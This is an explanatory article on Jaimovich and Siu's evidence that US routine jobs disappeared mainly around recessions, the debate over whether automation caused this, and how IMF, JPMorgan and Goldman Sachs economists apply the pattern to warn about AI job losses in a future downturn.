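# Nir Jaimovich's evidence on routine jobs and recessions in the debate over AI and employment

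## What Jaimovich and Siu found about routine jobs and recessions

Routine jobs consist mostly of tasks that follow well-defined procedures, such as filing records, serving at a bank counter or running a machine on an assembly line. Between 1990 and 2017 the share of American adults in such jobs fell by about a quarter. Most of that fall came in and around the recessions that ended in 1991, 2001 and 2009, and the jobs did not return in the expansions that followed. Since 2024 economists at the International Monetary Fund, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs have drawn on this pattern to argue that job losses from AI will be concentrated in the next downturn.

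The economists Nir Jaimovich, then at Duke University and later at the University of Zurich, and Henry Siu of the University of British Columbia described this pattern in a 2012 working paper, *The Trend is the Cycle*. They published the final version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2020 as *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*. It extends the data to December 2017 and slightly changes a few of the numbers.

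### Four groups of occupations

Jaimovich and Siu classify occupations as cognitive or manual, depending on whether the work is mental or physical, and as routine or non-routine. An occupation is routine if a set of instructions could describe its tasks, and non-routine if it requires flexibility, creativity, problem-solving or dealing with people.

| Group | Official categories it covers | Examples |
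| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-routine cognitive | Management, business and financial; professional | Physicians, financial analysts, computer programmers, economists |
| Routine cognitive | Sales; office and administrative support | Secretaries, bank tellers, retail salespeople, travel agents |
| Routine manual | Production; transportation; construction; installation and repair | Machine operators, mechanics, cement masons, meat processing workers |
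| Non-routine manual | Services | Janitors, gardeners, bartenders, home health aides |

Jaimovich and Siu sort jobs coarsely, counting every sales job and every driving job as routine. A finer scheme by the economists David Autor and David Dorn, which grades 330 occupations by the tasks people do in them, classifies only 15 differently. A stricter index, which weighs routine tasks against manual and abstract ones, would drop drivers, builders and mechanics from the routine group. When Jaimovich and Siu redrew their series using that index, it kept its shape.

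Routine jobs, both cognitive and manual, tend to be in the middle of the wage distribution. Non-routine cognitive jobs mostly pay more, and non-routine manual jobs mostly pay less. So when routine work shrinks, employment shifts towards the two ends of the distribution, which economists call job polarization. Routine occupations made up 58% of US employment in 1981 and 44% in 2011, according to the 2012 version of the paper.

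The other phenomenon in the published title is the jobless recovery, when output grows after a recession but employment stays flat or keeps falling. US recoveries before the mid-1980s did not follow this pattern. Economists had written about both phenomena for years but had not agreed on what caused jobless recoveries.

### A staircase instead of a slope

The data come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. Jaimovich and Siu start in July 1967, because the survey had known problems before then, and they divide the number of people working in each group by the civilian population aged 16 and over. This per capita measure shows whether a group is actually shrinking, whereas its share of total employment can fall just because other groups grow faster.

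Routine employment fell 29 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm), or about 25%, from its peak in 1990 to the end of 2017, a loss of roughly eight jobs for every hundred adults. In *Jobless Recoveries* (2015), a plain-language account for the think tank Third Way, Siu and Jaimovich describe a drop in the share of adults with routine jobs from about one in three in the mid-1980s to one in four.

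Routine employment drops around each recession, then stays roughly level until the next one. Jaimovich and Siu measure the decline around each of the three recessions, from six months before it began to six months after it ended, using the National Bureau of Economic Research's dates. They find that 88% of the 29-point fall happened during these three periods.

The recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 each lasted 8 months, and the one of 2007–09 lasted 18. Adding twelve months to each gives windows that cover 70 of about 330 months. If routine jobs had disappeared at an even pace, about 21% of the loss would have fallen inside these windows, instead of 88%. Per month, the loss was some 27 times faster inside the windows than outside them.

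The 2012 version has a higher figure, 92% of a 28-point fall. It rests on data that stop in December 2011.

### Why the recoveries were jobless

Jaimovich and Siu use the same occupational split to explain what happened to total employment. The table shows how long recoveries took, as measured in the 2012 version of the paper. Each recession is labeled with the year of its trough.

| Recession | Months after the trough until employment began to rise | Months until employment regained its trough level | Months until output regained half its loss |
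| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 1982 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1991 | 18 | 31 | 9 |
| 2001 | 23 | 55 | 3 |
| 2009 | 23 | not by end of data | 15 |

Later revisions put the 1991 turnaround in employment at 17 months, so employment took 17 to 23 months to start recovering in the recent recessions, compared with 2 to 6 months in the early ones. This slowdown was specific to employment. Output regained half its loss in about nine months on average after 1990, up only slightly from about seven before.

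Jaimovich and Siu calculate that routine jobs made up 89% of the jobs lost in the 1991 recession, 91% in 2001 and 94% in 2009, though only about half of all jobs were routine. Non-routine employment fell slightly or kept growing.

Routine jobs also accounted for the net job loss in the older recessions, averaging 113% of it across 1970, 1975 and 1982. The figure can pass 100% because non-routine employment was growing in 1982 while total employment fell. Before 1990, though, routine jobs came back after recessions, starting within about seven months of the trough. After the 1991 trough they fell another 1.8% in two years, after 2001 another 2.8%, and after 2009 another 2.3%, on top of an 11.8% fall during that recession. At the end of 2017, more than eight years into the expansion, per capita routine employment was still 3.9% below its level at the 2009 trough.

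To see whether this could account for jobless recoveries in the whole economy, Jaimovich and Siu ask what would have happened had routine jobs recovered in the old way. The exercise goes like this:

1. Take the path of per capita routine employment over the 24 months after the troughs of 1970, 1975 and 1982, and average the three. The averaged path falls for five months and then turns up.
2. Stretch or shrink that path so that its initial fall matches what routine employment really did in the first five months after the 1991, 2001 or 2009 trough.
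3. For 2009 the path needs stretching, which would also exaggerate the rebound. So from month 12 onwards use the plain average.
4. Add the real figures for non-routine employment, and read off the total.

In this counterfactual, total employment starts to rise 5 months after the 1991 and 2001 troughs and 7 months after the 2009 trough. It passes its level at the trough within 10 months in 1991 and 2001, but takes 18 months after 2009, partly because non-routine employment was also falling.

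Some of this follows from the set-up, since the borrowed path turns up at month five and routine employment has to do the same. It was less obvious that total employment would follow, because by then half of all workers were in other jobs. When Jaimovich and Siu ran the reverse test, giving non-routine jobs their old recovery path and leaving routine jobs alone, total employment showed no clear recovery after any of the three recessions. This accounting shows which occupations the missing recovery was in, but not why they stopped recovering.

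The same contrast appears within states. Jaimovich and Siu compare 34 states that had a recession around 1982 with 35 that had one around 2009. In the two years after the 1982 trough, the median state added jobs equal to 156% of those it had lost. After 2009, the median state kept losing jobs, and no state returned to its earlier peak within two years. If routine jobs had recovered as they did after 1982, the median state would have added jobs equal to 128% of its losses.

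Jaimovich and Siu have less evidence from outside the United States. Across 14 industrialized countries, employment used to rebound in the year after a recession, but since 1990 it has tended to keep falling. This comparison isn't broken down by occupation, so it shows only that recoveries weakened in the same period that polarization set in. Jaimovich and Siu conclude that the link between the two outside the United States needs more study.

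### Is "routine" another name for factory work or low education?

The stepwise loss of routine jobs in recessions may just reflect the decline of manufacturing. Manufacturing and construction always do badly in recessions, manufacturing's share of employment has been shrinking for decades, and 68% of manufacturing jobs after the Great Recession were routine, compared with 44% of jobs in the whole economy.

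Jaimovich and Siu find that per capita routine employment fell 22 log points after 1990 even outside manufacturing. Manufacturing accounts for 37% of the total routine loss and construction for 6%, so more than half of it happened elsewhere in the economy. They also rerun the counterfactual with manufacturing in place of routine jobs. If factories had rehired as they did after the early recessions, employment would have regained its 1991 trough level after 23 months instead of 31, which is faster but still slow compared with the early recoveries. After the 2001 and 2009 recessions, it would have remained below the trough level for the full two years. The same test for construction changes almost nothing.

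The rerun is a little unfair as a test of manufacturing, because an industry whose share of employment fell from about 18% to under 10% could not move the total as much as a group with half of all employment. The comparison with non-routine jobs is more informative because that group is similar in size, and routine jobs do stand out against it. The 37% figure doesn't have this problem, and the reply relies mostly on it.

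Workers' education does not explain the losses in routine jobs. People with a high school diploma or less lose work more readily in recessions, and their share of the labor force has been falling. But among high school graduates, the losses were much larger in routine jobs, such as machine operator, than in non-routine jobs, such as janitor. Their per capita employment in routine jobs fell 3.6%, 4.0% and 13.2% in the three recessions, compared with 0.9%, 0.2% and 0.5% in non-routine jobs. Among people with some college but no degree, routine employment has fallen 7% since 1990, while non-routine employment has risen 24%.

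### What a falling trend does by itself

The 88% figure has a more basic problem, which the checks on industry and education don't address. A series that rises and falls with the business cycle around a declining trend will tend to have most of its net loss in recessions, even if the trend never speeds up.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an occupation starts with 100 jobs and something, such as automation, removes one job a year. The occupation also loses eight jobs to the business cycle in a two-year recession and regains them over the next eight years of expansion. In the recession it loses 2 jobs to the trend and 8 to the cycle, which leaves 90. In the expansion it loses 8 to the trend and regains 8 from the cycle, so it stays at 90. All of the decade's net loss occurs in the recession, and over repeated cycles employment falls in steps. If the trend instead adds one job a year, the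 same cycle takes the occupation down to 94 and then up to 110, which looks like a healthy recovery.

The 88% figure correctly describes when routine employment fell, but it is weak evidence that recessions destroyed the jobs. In the invented case, the decade would also have ended at 90 without a recession. Routine jobs were already more cyclical than others before 1990, so once their trend turned down, much of the loss was bound to occur in downturns. The claim that employers automate faster in a slump needs other evidence.

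The objection has less force against the jobless recoveries. The invented staircase depends on a rebound spread over eight years, but real routine jobs used to rebound fast. Spread evenly, the 29-point fall is about one log point a year, or two over the two years after a trough. If routine jobs had regained even half of what they lost in the 2009 recession, they would have risen by several percent in those two years despite the trend, but they fell 2.3%. The falls of 1.8% and 2.8% after the two earlier troughs are also about what the trend alone would produce with no rebound. A steady decline added to the old cycle therefore does not reproduce the data, because the rebound changed too.

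The 2012 version of Jaimovich and Siu's paper includes a job-search model in which routine-biased technical change (technical progress that replaces labor mainly in routine tasks) follows a steady trend, yet job losses are still concentrated in recessions. Their explanation therefore doesn't require technology to advance faster during recessions.

### Routine employment since 2017

The 2020 recession hit different workers than earlier ones had. Philadelphia Fed researchers report in *Labor Market Recovery During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) that low-wage, non-routine manual service jobs suffered most while manufacturing did relatively well, and they expected a quicker recovery for that reason. Average employment fell from 157.5 million in 2019 to 147.8 million in 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by occupation, sex, and age*, and managers and professionals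 accounted for only 0.6 million of the drop. Ding, an economist at the Philadelphia Fed, warned in September 2020 that automatable jobs lost in the pandemic could be lost permanently, as they had been after the Great Recession.

That did not happen to routine work as a whole on anything like the scale of 2009. The table adds up the six official categories that make up the routine group, using Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for 2017, 2023 and 2025 and its monthly count for September 2026.

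| | Sales and office jobs (millions) | Routine manual jobs (millions) | All routine jobs (millions) | Share of employment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 33.6 | 30.9 | 64.5 | 42.1% |
| 2023 | 30.3 | 33.3 | 63.6 | 39.5% |
| 2025 | 30.6 | 33.3 | 63.9 | 39.1% |
| September 2026 | 30.1 | 32.8 | 62.9 | 38.5% |

By 2023 the number of routine jobs was within 1.4% of its 2017 level. The adult population grew, so the per capita fall was larger, but these are annual head counts and can't show how much of the fall came in the months around the recession. They are also rough, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics reclassified occupations in January 2020 and cautions against strict comparison across that date. Single months are noisy too. Routine employment rose by about 0.6 million from January 2025 to January 2026, but *Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted*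 (2026), from the same agency, shows a fall of 0.5 million from March to March.

Sales and office jobs have fallen about 10% since 2017, while routine manual jobs have grown because transportation and warehouse-type jobs rose from 9.4 million to 12.3 million. Routine employment would have fallen by about a tenth on the stricter index, which leaves out drivers, builders and mechanics.

Polarization seems to have stopped. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, find that low-paid occupations are now declining along with middle-paid ones, and only highly paid ones are growing. From 2016 to 2022, low-skilled and middle-skilled jobs each lost about 2 percentage points of employment, and high-skilled jobs gained slightly more than 4, according to their figures as quoted in *The Changing US Labor Market* (2024), a Conversable Economist blog post. Retail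 sales jobs fell by a quarter in a decade, which Deming and his co-authors attribute mainly to online shopping.

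## Whether automation explains the losses, and how Autor, Acemoglu and Restrepo compare

Jaimovich and Siu measured when routine jobs disappeared but did not test why. To explain the losses, they cite a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane and the research that followed it. They take this work to show that polarization comes mainly from technology that replaces labor in routine tasks, with offshoring as a possible second cause.

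Three easily confused lines of research on machines and jobs address different questions. Autor and his co-authors study which tasks machines take over. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo study how many jobs and how much pay are lost on balance. Jaimovich and Siu study when the losses come. Machines could take over routine tasks without reducing total employment, and they could reduce total employment without recessions playing any part.

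### Which tasks machines take

Autor, Levy and Murnane reasoned that because computers follow explicit rules, they can replace people in routine tasks but mostly assist them in others. They predicted that as computers got cheaper, employers would use fewer people for routine tasks and more for the rest. Using US job descriptions and employment data from 1960 to 1998, they found that routine work declined most in the industries that computerized fastest.

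Industries that buy many computers may differ in other ways, so this correlation doesn't settle the cause. Tax changes make a better test, because they give firms a reason to buy computers that has little to do with their staffing. Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues (2020), in *The Macroeconomics of Automation*, cite two studies of this kind, one British and one American. In both, firms with more incentive to invest in information technology ended up with fewer workers in routine tasks, while workers in non-routine cognitive tasks gained. This is fairly good evidence that routine-biased technical change is real, though it doesn't show how much of the national decline such change caused.

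### Why automation can raise or lower the demand for labor

Acemoglu and Restrepo describe production as a set of tasks, each done by either labor or machines. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) they separate three effects of technology on the demand for labor. Displacement is the loss of work when machines take over a task. The productivity effect raises demand for labor in the tasks that people still do, because automation lowers costs and people buy more of the product or spend the savings elsewhere. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks in which labor has the advantage.

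Suppose a workshop sells 1,000 chairs a month. Each takes 10 hours of work at $20 an hour, so a chair costs $200 to make. A machine then takes over 4 of those hours for $10 per chair, cutting the total cost to $130. The effect on employment depends on how many more chairs people buy at the lower price.

| | Chairs sold | Hours of work per chair | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the machine | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
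| Machine, sales unchanged | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 |
| Machine, sales up by a fifth | 1,200 | 6 | 7,200 |
| Machine, sales doubled | 2,000 | 6 | 12,000 |
| Machine, sales up by a fifth, and 3 hours of new custom design work per chair | 1,200 | 9 | 10,800 |

With the same machine in every case, the workshop needs more labor than before only if sales rise by more than two-thirds or new tasks appear. A machine that cost $75 per chair instead of $10 would be worse for the workers. It would displace the same four hours of labor but lower the cost of a chair only to $195, so sales would hardly change.

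*Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Bivens and Zipperer, 2024) summarizes 2018 estimates by Autor and Anna Salomons of how a 1% rise in one sector's productivity affects employment. Employment in that sector falls by about 0.1%. Spending from the extra income adds back almost as much employment elsewhere, and cheaper supplies to other industries add nearly twice as much again. These are averages over all kinds of productivity growth, not just automation.

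### Robots and new kinds of work

Acemoglu and Restrepo's best-known estimate of the net effect is in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They divided the United States into commuting zones, which are local labor markets, and calculated each zone's exposure to industrial robots from its earlier mix of industries and the spread of robots in each industry. A zone with many car factories, for example, was highly exposed. To avoid picking up changes peculiar to American industries, they used the spread of robots in European countries to predict their spread in the US. Between 1990 and 2007, employment and wages did worse in the more exposed zones. They estimate that nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

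Comparing zones shows only how much worse the exposed ones did than the others. It misses any benefit that people everywhere may get from cheaper cars, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to estimate the national effect. Mishel and Bivens (2017), in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, criticized an earlier version of the study, arguing that the national estimate rested on unrealistic assumptions and that the effect of robots was small in any case.

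The estimated job loss from robots is small next to the loss of routine jobs. The US added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period studied, which would mean a loss of about 0.2 jobs per hundred adults, whereas routine employment fell by about eight per hundred between 1990 and 2017. The comparison is rough, since the periods differ and the robot figure is net of jobs gained elsewhere. But industrial robots can't be the main explanation for a decline that also included secretaries and bank tellers. If automation is the main explanation, most of it must have been computers and software.

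*New Frontiers* (2024), by Autor, Caroline Chin, Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, measures reinstatement by comparing the job titles that the Census Bureau has recorded over the decades. It finds that about 60% of workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then it has mostly been in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, which partly explains why the share of middle-paid jobs shrank.

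None of this research gives recessions a special role. In the task model, a firm automates once the machine is cheaper than the worker, and machine prices tend to fall gradually in both booms and recessions. The robot study compares changes over many years, and the new-work study compares decades, so neither could show whether a job disappeared in a boom or a recession.

### Why employers might automate in a slump

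Businesses may reorganize during recessions partly because they have less output to lose. Suppose a factory earns $100,000 a week in good times and $30,000 in a recession. Installing a new production line would close it for four weeks and bring future savings worth $250,000 after paying for the equipment. In good times the closure would cost $400,000 in lost earnings, so the owner waits. In a recession it would cost $120,000, so the owner goes ahead.

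Alexandr Kopytov, Nikolai Roussanov and Mathieu Taschereau-Dumouchel built a model of the whole economy around this idea in *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?* (2018). In the model, firms adopt new technology and workers learn new skills mostly in downturns, when they give up less by doing so. This deepens recessions but speeds up the move to the new technology. The model can reproduce both the long decline in routine employment and its sharp fall in the Great Recession, which makes the mechanism plausible but isn't evidence that firms behaved this way.

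Firms may also automate in good times and put off the layoffs. For example, an office with ten clerks might buy software in a good year that leaves enough work for only seven. It keeps all ten because it can afford to, and because dismissing people is expensive and bad for morale. When sales fall in a recession, it cuts the staff to six, and in the recovery it hires one back. The office permanently loses three jobs during the recession, although it bought the software earlier.

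These explanations differ on when firms invest. If firms reorganize in slumps because doing so then sacrifices less output, spending on new technology should hold up unusually well, while delayed layoffs require no new spending. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, found that the use of information technology rises and falls with the business cycle like that of other capital, and that this was as true after 1985 as before, both in the United States and across their whole sample. This counts against a general surge in computer purchases during recessions, but it does not rule out that particular firms reorganized or made better use of equipment they already had.

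### Evidence from American employers and occupations

The most direct evidence that a recession sped up automation comes from job advertisements. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared metropolitan areas that the Great Recession hit hard with less affected areas. Employers in the hard-hit areas raised their skill requirements by more, and the gap remained at the end of 2015. Investment also rose more in the areas and firms where skill requirements rose more. The effect was strongest in routine cognitive occupations, such as clerical work, where wages also rose relative to other occupations.

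Automation fits the evidence better than employers' pickiness, which is a simpler explanation for some of it. Bivens and Zipperer point out that employers in the 2010s had more applicants than they could easily handle, and many asked for qualifications the work did not really need. But pickiness alone should have faded as applicants became scarcer, and it would not explain the higher investment or the rising wages. The study covers only one recession, though, and since it compares areas with each other, it can't show how many jobs were lost nationally because automation sped up.

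Hershbein and Kahn don't commit to one mechanism. According to Dutta's summary of the study for the Richmond Fed, they lean towards the explanation that recessions close less productive firms, leaving those that already use newer technology. An earlier draft, Hershbein and Kahn (2016), has evidence both that existing firms raised their requirements and that hiring shifted from older firms to newer ones. In a passage reproduced in the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, they write that when these changes come in a recession, many people's skills lose value at once, and retraining has to happen on a much larger scale than if the change were gradual.

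Gaggl and Kaufmann (2015), in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, tested whether routine employment began to behave differently around 1990. They took quarterly data on 21 groups of occupations from 1976 to 2013 and used a statistical model to sort them into two clusters by how their employment moved over the business cycle, with no information about tasks. The clusters nearly matched the usual routine and non-routine groups. The model also allowed for a single lasting change in growth rates, and the date estimated from the data fell in the 1990–91 recession. The table shows the typical growth in per capita employment in each cluster, in percent per quarter.

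| | Before the break | After the break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine, in expansions | +0.19 | −0.02 |
| Routine, in recessions | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Non-routine, in expansions | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Non-routine, in recessions | +0.38 | +0.27 |

Gaggl and Kaufmann estimate that without the break, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly after each of the three recessions. A steady downward trend alone seems unlikely to explain the staircase. It would lower growth by about the same amount in expansions and recessions, but growth in routine employment fell by 0.2 points a quarter in expansions and by 0.6 in recessions.

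The extra losses in recessions might reflect worse recessions, since one of the three was the Great Recession. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan argued in 2012 that large shocks to the whole economy caused the jobless recoveries and that polarization played only a minor part. Gaggl and Kaufmann answer that the change was concentrated in routine jobs, while non-routine jobs typically kept growing even in recessions. That answer is incomplete because routine jobs were always more cyclical, so a larger shock would hit them harder anyway. The model also dates a change in how employment behaved but doesn't measure technology, so other causes could have produced the change.

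Differences between states support the same conclusion. Jaimovich and Siu cite a 2018 study by John Burger and Jeremy Schwartz, who found that a state was more likely to have a jobless recovery if the share of its workers in routine jobs was already falling faster when the recession began.

### Other countries had the technology too

Computers and robots spread through all rich countries, and so did job polarization. If technology caused the jobless recoveries in the United States, they should have appeared in the others too. Graetz and Michaels looked for them after 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011, with data on 28 industries in each country.

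Graetz and Michaels found that employment grew slowly after recessions throughout the period, but not significantly more slowly after 1985, even though output recovered less well than before. Industries that relied heavily on routine tasks did not have worse job recoveries after 1985 than other industries, and neither did industries whose work robots could do. Middle-skilled workers did not fare worse in the routine-intensive industries either. Industries with a lot of information technology were the one partial exception, adding jobs more slowly in the first year of recent recoveries but not in the second. When Graetz and Michaels ran the same tests on the United States alone, they found the pattern that Jaimovich and Siu describe.

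This is the strongest evidence against technology as a sufficient cause, but the test has weaknesses. Graetz and Michaels classify industries rather than occupations, although most of the shift away from routine work has happened within industries. Their measure puts transportation among the least routine industries, while Jaimovich and Siu count driving as routine. After 1985, routine-intensive industries had slower long-run job growth in the United States but not in the other countries, so those countries may have had no declining trend that could be concentrated in recessions.

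The result also depends on how recoveries are measured. Jaimovich and Siu compare 14 countries and do find weaker job recoveries since 1990, but they divide each recovery by the size of the job loss before it, while Graetz and Michaels use yearly growth in hours worked. Jaimovich and Siu also cite a study of Japan that replicates their result, and a 16-country comparison by Gaggl and Kaufmann in which job recoveries slowed relative to output, though less than in the US.

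Even so, something about the United States seems to have mattered, and Graetz and Michaels mention two possible reasons from other economists' work. Congress has repeatedly extended unemployment benefits in recessions, which may lead people to hold out for better pay and so slow hiring. The decline of unions may also have made it easier for firms to replace workers during a downturn. Neither explanation rules out a role for technology. A weaker union, for instance, would make it easier to lay off clerks whose work software already does.

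### The case for policy and bargaining power

The economists Bivens and Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the labor movement, go further and give technology little weight. They blame high unemployment and slow wage growth since 1979 on policy choices that weakened workers: the failure to protect union organizing, long periods without a rise in the federal minimum wage, and too little effort to keep unemployment low. They note that unemployment was low and wage growth healthy in the late 1990s, while the internet was spreading. They also note that since 2000 the employment rate of people with a high school education but no degree has dropped sharply in the United States but not in the other G7 economies, which had access to the same technology.

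Their most specific evidence against automation as the explanation for the losses is that employment has been shifting between occupations more slowly. The equivalent of 13.2% of employment shifted in the 1970s, about 9% in the 1980s and 1990s, and about 6% per decade after 2000. If machines were displacing people on a new scale, the share should have risen.

This is a good argument against the idea that technology has been upending the whole labor market, but a weaker one against the decline of routine work. The routine share of employment fell by about 4 percentage points a decade between 1982 and 2017, well within a total shift of 6% to 9%. Bargaining power also explains low pay better than it explains why the losses fell on machine operators and not on janitors, who had little bargaining power either. It may well help explain why American employers cut so many jobs in recessions.

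### Who left routine work, and how much automation explains

In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) tracked how people moved between routine jobs, other jobs and not working. They found that the decline in routine jobs came mainly from changes in how likely people were to make these moves, especially among the young. Only a small part came from changes in the make-up of the population.

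In *Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2017), Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu found that the loss of routine manual jobs was concentrated among men with no more than a high school education, who increasingly ended up in low-paid service jobs or out of work. They also built a standard model of the labor market, in which people choose whether to work and in what occupation, and added better automation technology to it. This accounted for only a relatively small part of the fall in routine employment and of the matching rises in low-paid service work and in the number of people without jobs.

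A later model gives automation a larger role. In the final version of *The Macroeconomics of Automation*, Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues (2021) study men aged 18 to 65 without a college degree. Between 1989 and 2017, these men's routine employment fell by 17%. The share outside the labor force rose from 15.1% to 23.1%, and the share in non-routine manual jobs rose from 11.1% to 14.3%. Their unemployment rate hardly changed, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

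To estimate automation's role, Jaimovich and colleagues changed one thing in their model, cutting the price of information and communication technology by 68%, as happened over the same years. Routine employment in the model falls by 10%, so automation explains more than half of the actual decline. They attribute the rest to forces such as trade. The result depends on how easily machines replace routine workers, which the economists could not observe directly. They chose values that made the model match firms' purchases of technology as it got cheaper, and how the workers who left routine jobs divided between service work and leaving the labor force. The model's match with that division is therefore not independent evidence. The model also compares the economy of 1989 with that of 2017 and contains no recessions, so it supports automation as a cause of the decline but provides no evidence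 about the timing.

In the model, high-skilled workers, who also own the firms, gain the equivalent of 27% more consumption. Workers who stay in routine jobs lose 9.4%, those who move to manual service jobs lose 3.4%, and those who leave the labor force lose 4.8%. People who were in service jobs all along gain 3%, because their wages rise.

Jaimovich and colleagues use the model to compare five policies, with high-wage workers bearing the cost of any tax increase.

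| Policy | Output | Labor force participation | Who gains | Who loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain people outside the labor force for manual service jobs | Rises | Rises | Trainees, high-skilled workers | People already in those jobs |
| Retrain the abler routine workers for professional jobs | Rises | Rises | Trainees, other low-skilled workers | People already in professional jobs |
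| Universal basic income | Falls | Falls | Low-skilled workers | High-skilled workers |
| Larger payments to people outside the labor force | Falls | Falls | Low-skilled workers | High-skilled workers |
| More progressive taxes | No change | Rises | Low-skilled workers | High-skilled workers, but by less |

Retraining hurts people already in the target occupation because the newcomers push down their wages. It still pays for itself in the model because, as more people work, the government spends less on support and can lower taxes on high-wage workers. In the 2020 version, higher unemployment benefits, the policy most closely tied to recessions, modestly improved the average welfare of every group.

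## How the finding is used to warn about AI in the next recession

Economists at the IMF and the banks, not Jaimovich and Siu, warn that AI will eliminate the most jobs in the next recession. In 2017, years before ChatGPT, Siu told a magazine that robots take jobs but also create new ones, and that people who lose their jobs need the flexibility and skills to adapt (UBC News, *Rise of the robots*, 2017).

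The argument about AI has four premises:

1. Employers cut routine jobs in recessions, and the jobs did not come back.
2. Automation was the underlying cause, and the recessions set the timing.
3. Generative AI can do to non-routine cognitive jobs, such as programmer or financial analyst, what computers did to routine ones.
4. While business is good, firms will hold back the layoffs that AI makes possible. They will make them in a downturn.

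If all four are true, the next recession will bring large and lasting losses of white-collar jobs.

Jaimovich and Siu's data support the first premise. Automation explains a good part of the decline in routine jobs, but the evidence that it explains the timing of that decline is weaker. Whether AI can replace professionals as computers replaced clerks is a separate question about the technology. The prediction of a sudden crisis rather than a slow change depends on the claim that firms will wait for a recession, which is hard to check while the economy is growing.

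### Gopinath's warning

In a May 2024 speech, *Crisis Amplifier?*, Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second-in-command, argued that in good times firms can afford to invest in automation and also keep workers who now contribute less, but in a downturn they let those workers go. She expected AI to put higher-skilled cognitive jobs at risk too, and cited an estimate that it could replace 30% of jobs in advanced economies, 20% in emerging markets and 18% in low-income countries.

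Besides the lost jobs, Gopinath worried that unemployed workers might default on their loans and that AI systems trained on data from ordinary times might perform badly in a crisis, selling assets all at once or spreading bad forecasts through supply chains. She wanted governments to stop taxing labor-replacing software and equipment more lightly than the kinds that assist workers, and she called for more training and more generous unemployment insurance. She said she was describing a risk, not making a prediction.

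Six months later, she said at a conference that companies were investing in AI but keeping their workers because profits were high (Confino, 2024, *Recession could create an 'abrupt shift' in AI adoption*). Policymakers should therefore take little comfort from stable employment. In March 2026, by then a professor at Harvard, she said that a recession in the next few years could eliminate far more jobs than the financial crisis had, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs, AI*.

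### How accurately she cites the paper

Gopinath names Jaimovich and Siu in the 2024 speech. The JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs economists describe the same pattern, but published accounts of their notes don't name either researcher.

According to Gopinath, Jaimovich and Siu show that nearly 90% of "automation related" US job losses since the mid-1980s came in the "first year of recessions". The number is right (the paper's figure is 88%), but neither quoted phrase is accurate. Jaimovich and Siu counted every routine job lost, whether to software, a cheaper foreign supplier or weak demand, and they didn't separately measure when jobs were lost to automation. In a later model, Jaimovich attributes somewhat more than half of the decline among men without degrees to automation.

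In their introduction, Jaimovich and Siu write that the losses occur "within a 12 month window" of recessions, which is easy to misread as a single year. They later explain that the window runs from six months before a recession starts to six months after it ends, so it lasts 20 months for each of the paper's first two recessions and 30 months for the third.

Gopinath also said that the loss of routine jobs drove almost all of the jobless recovery after 2008 in the US and Western Europe. Jaimovich and Siu's occupational data cover only the US, and Graetz and Michaels did not find the pattern in routine-intensive industries outside the US.

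### JPMorgan on white-collar jobs

Murat Tasci, a senior US economist at JPMorgan, applied the pattern to professionals in August 2025, in a note described in *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers* (Ma, 2025). He wrote that non-routine cognitive jobs barely dipped in past recessions and usually led the recovery, but he thought AI could end this in the next recession. These jobs now make up nearly 45% of US employment, up from 30% in the early 1980s. That is about the share routine jobs had when their failure to recover held back total employment.

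Tasci also called it "ominous" that, for the first time, more of the unemployed had last worked in non-routine cognitive jobs than in non-routine manual ones, such as food preparation and personal care.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two groups differ in size. Routine jobs are about 39% of employment, which leaves around 16% for non-routine manual work. If both groups have the same number of unemployed people, a professional's risk of unemployment is only about a third of a manual service worker's. J.P. Morgan states on its web page that the professionals' unemployment risk "has now surpassed" the manual workers', but Tasci's comparison of shares doesn't show that.

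He explains the timing by saying that a firm loses less output if it reorganizes around new technology in a slump, as when a factory installs a production line. Axios' *The next jobs downturn could mean an AI-induced purge* quotes him on this and compares it to manufacturing, where employment fell 26% between 2000 and 2019, mostly in steep drops during and after two recessions. Tasci warned that policymakers using interest-rate cuts and government stimulus would have to contend with AI as a new source of unemployment.

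### Goldman Sachs puts numbers on it

Two teams at Goldman Sachs have made the argument. In October 2025, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei wrote that AI's full effects on the labor market might not become apparent until a recession. A leading explanation, they wrote, is that companies use recessions to lay off people in less productive areas, particularly after hiring too many during a productivity boom (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare*). Their example was the recovery after the dot-com bust, when output picked up before employment did. They doubted that AI would cause very high unemployment.

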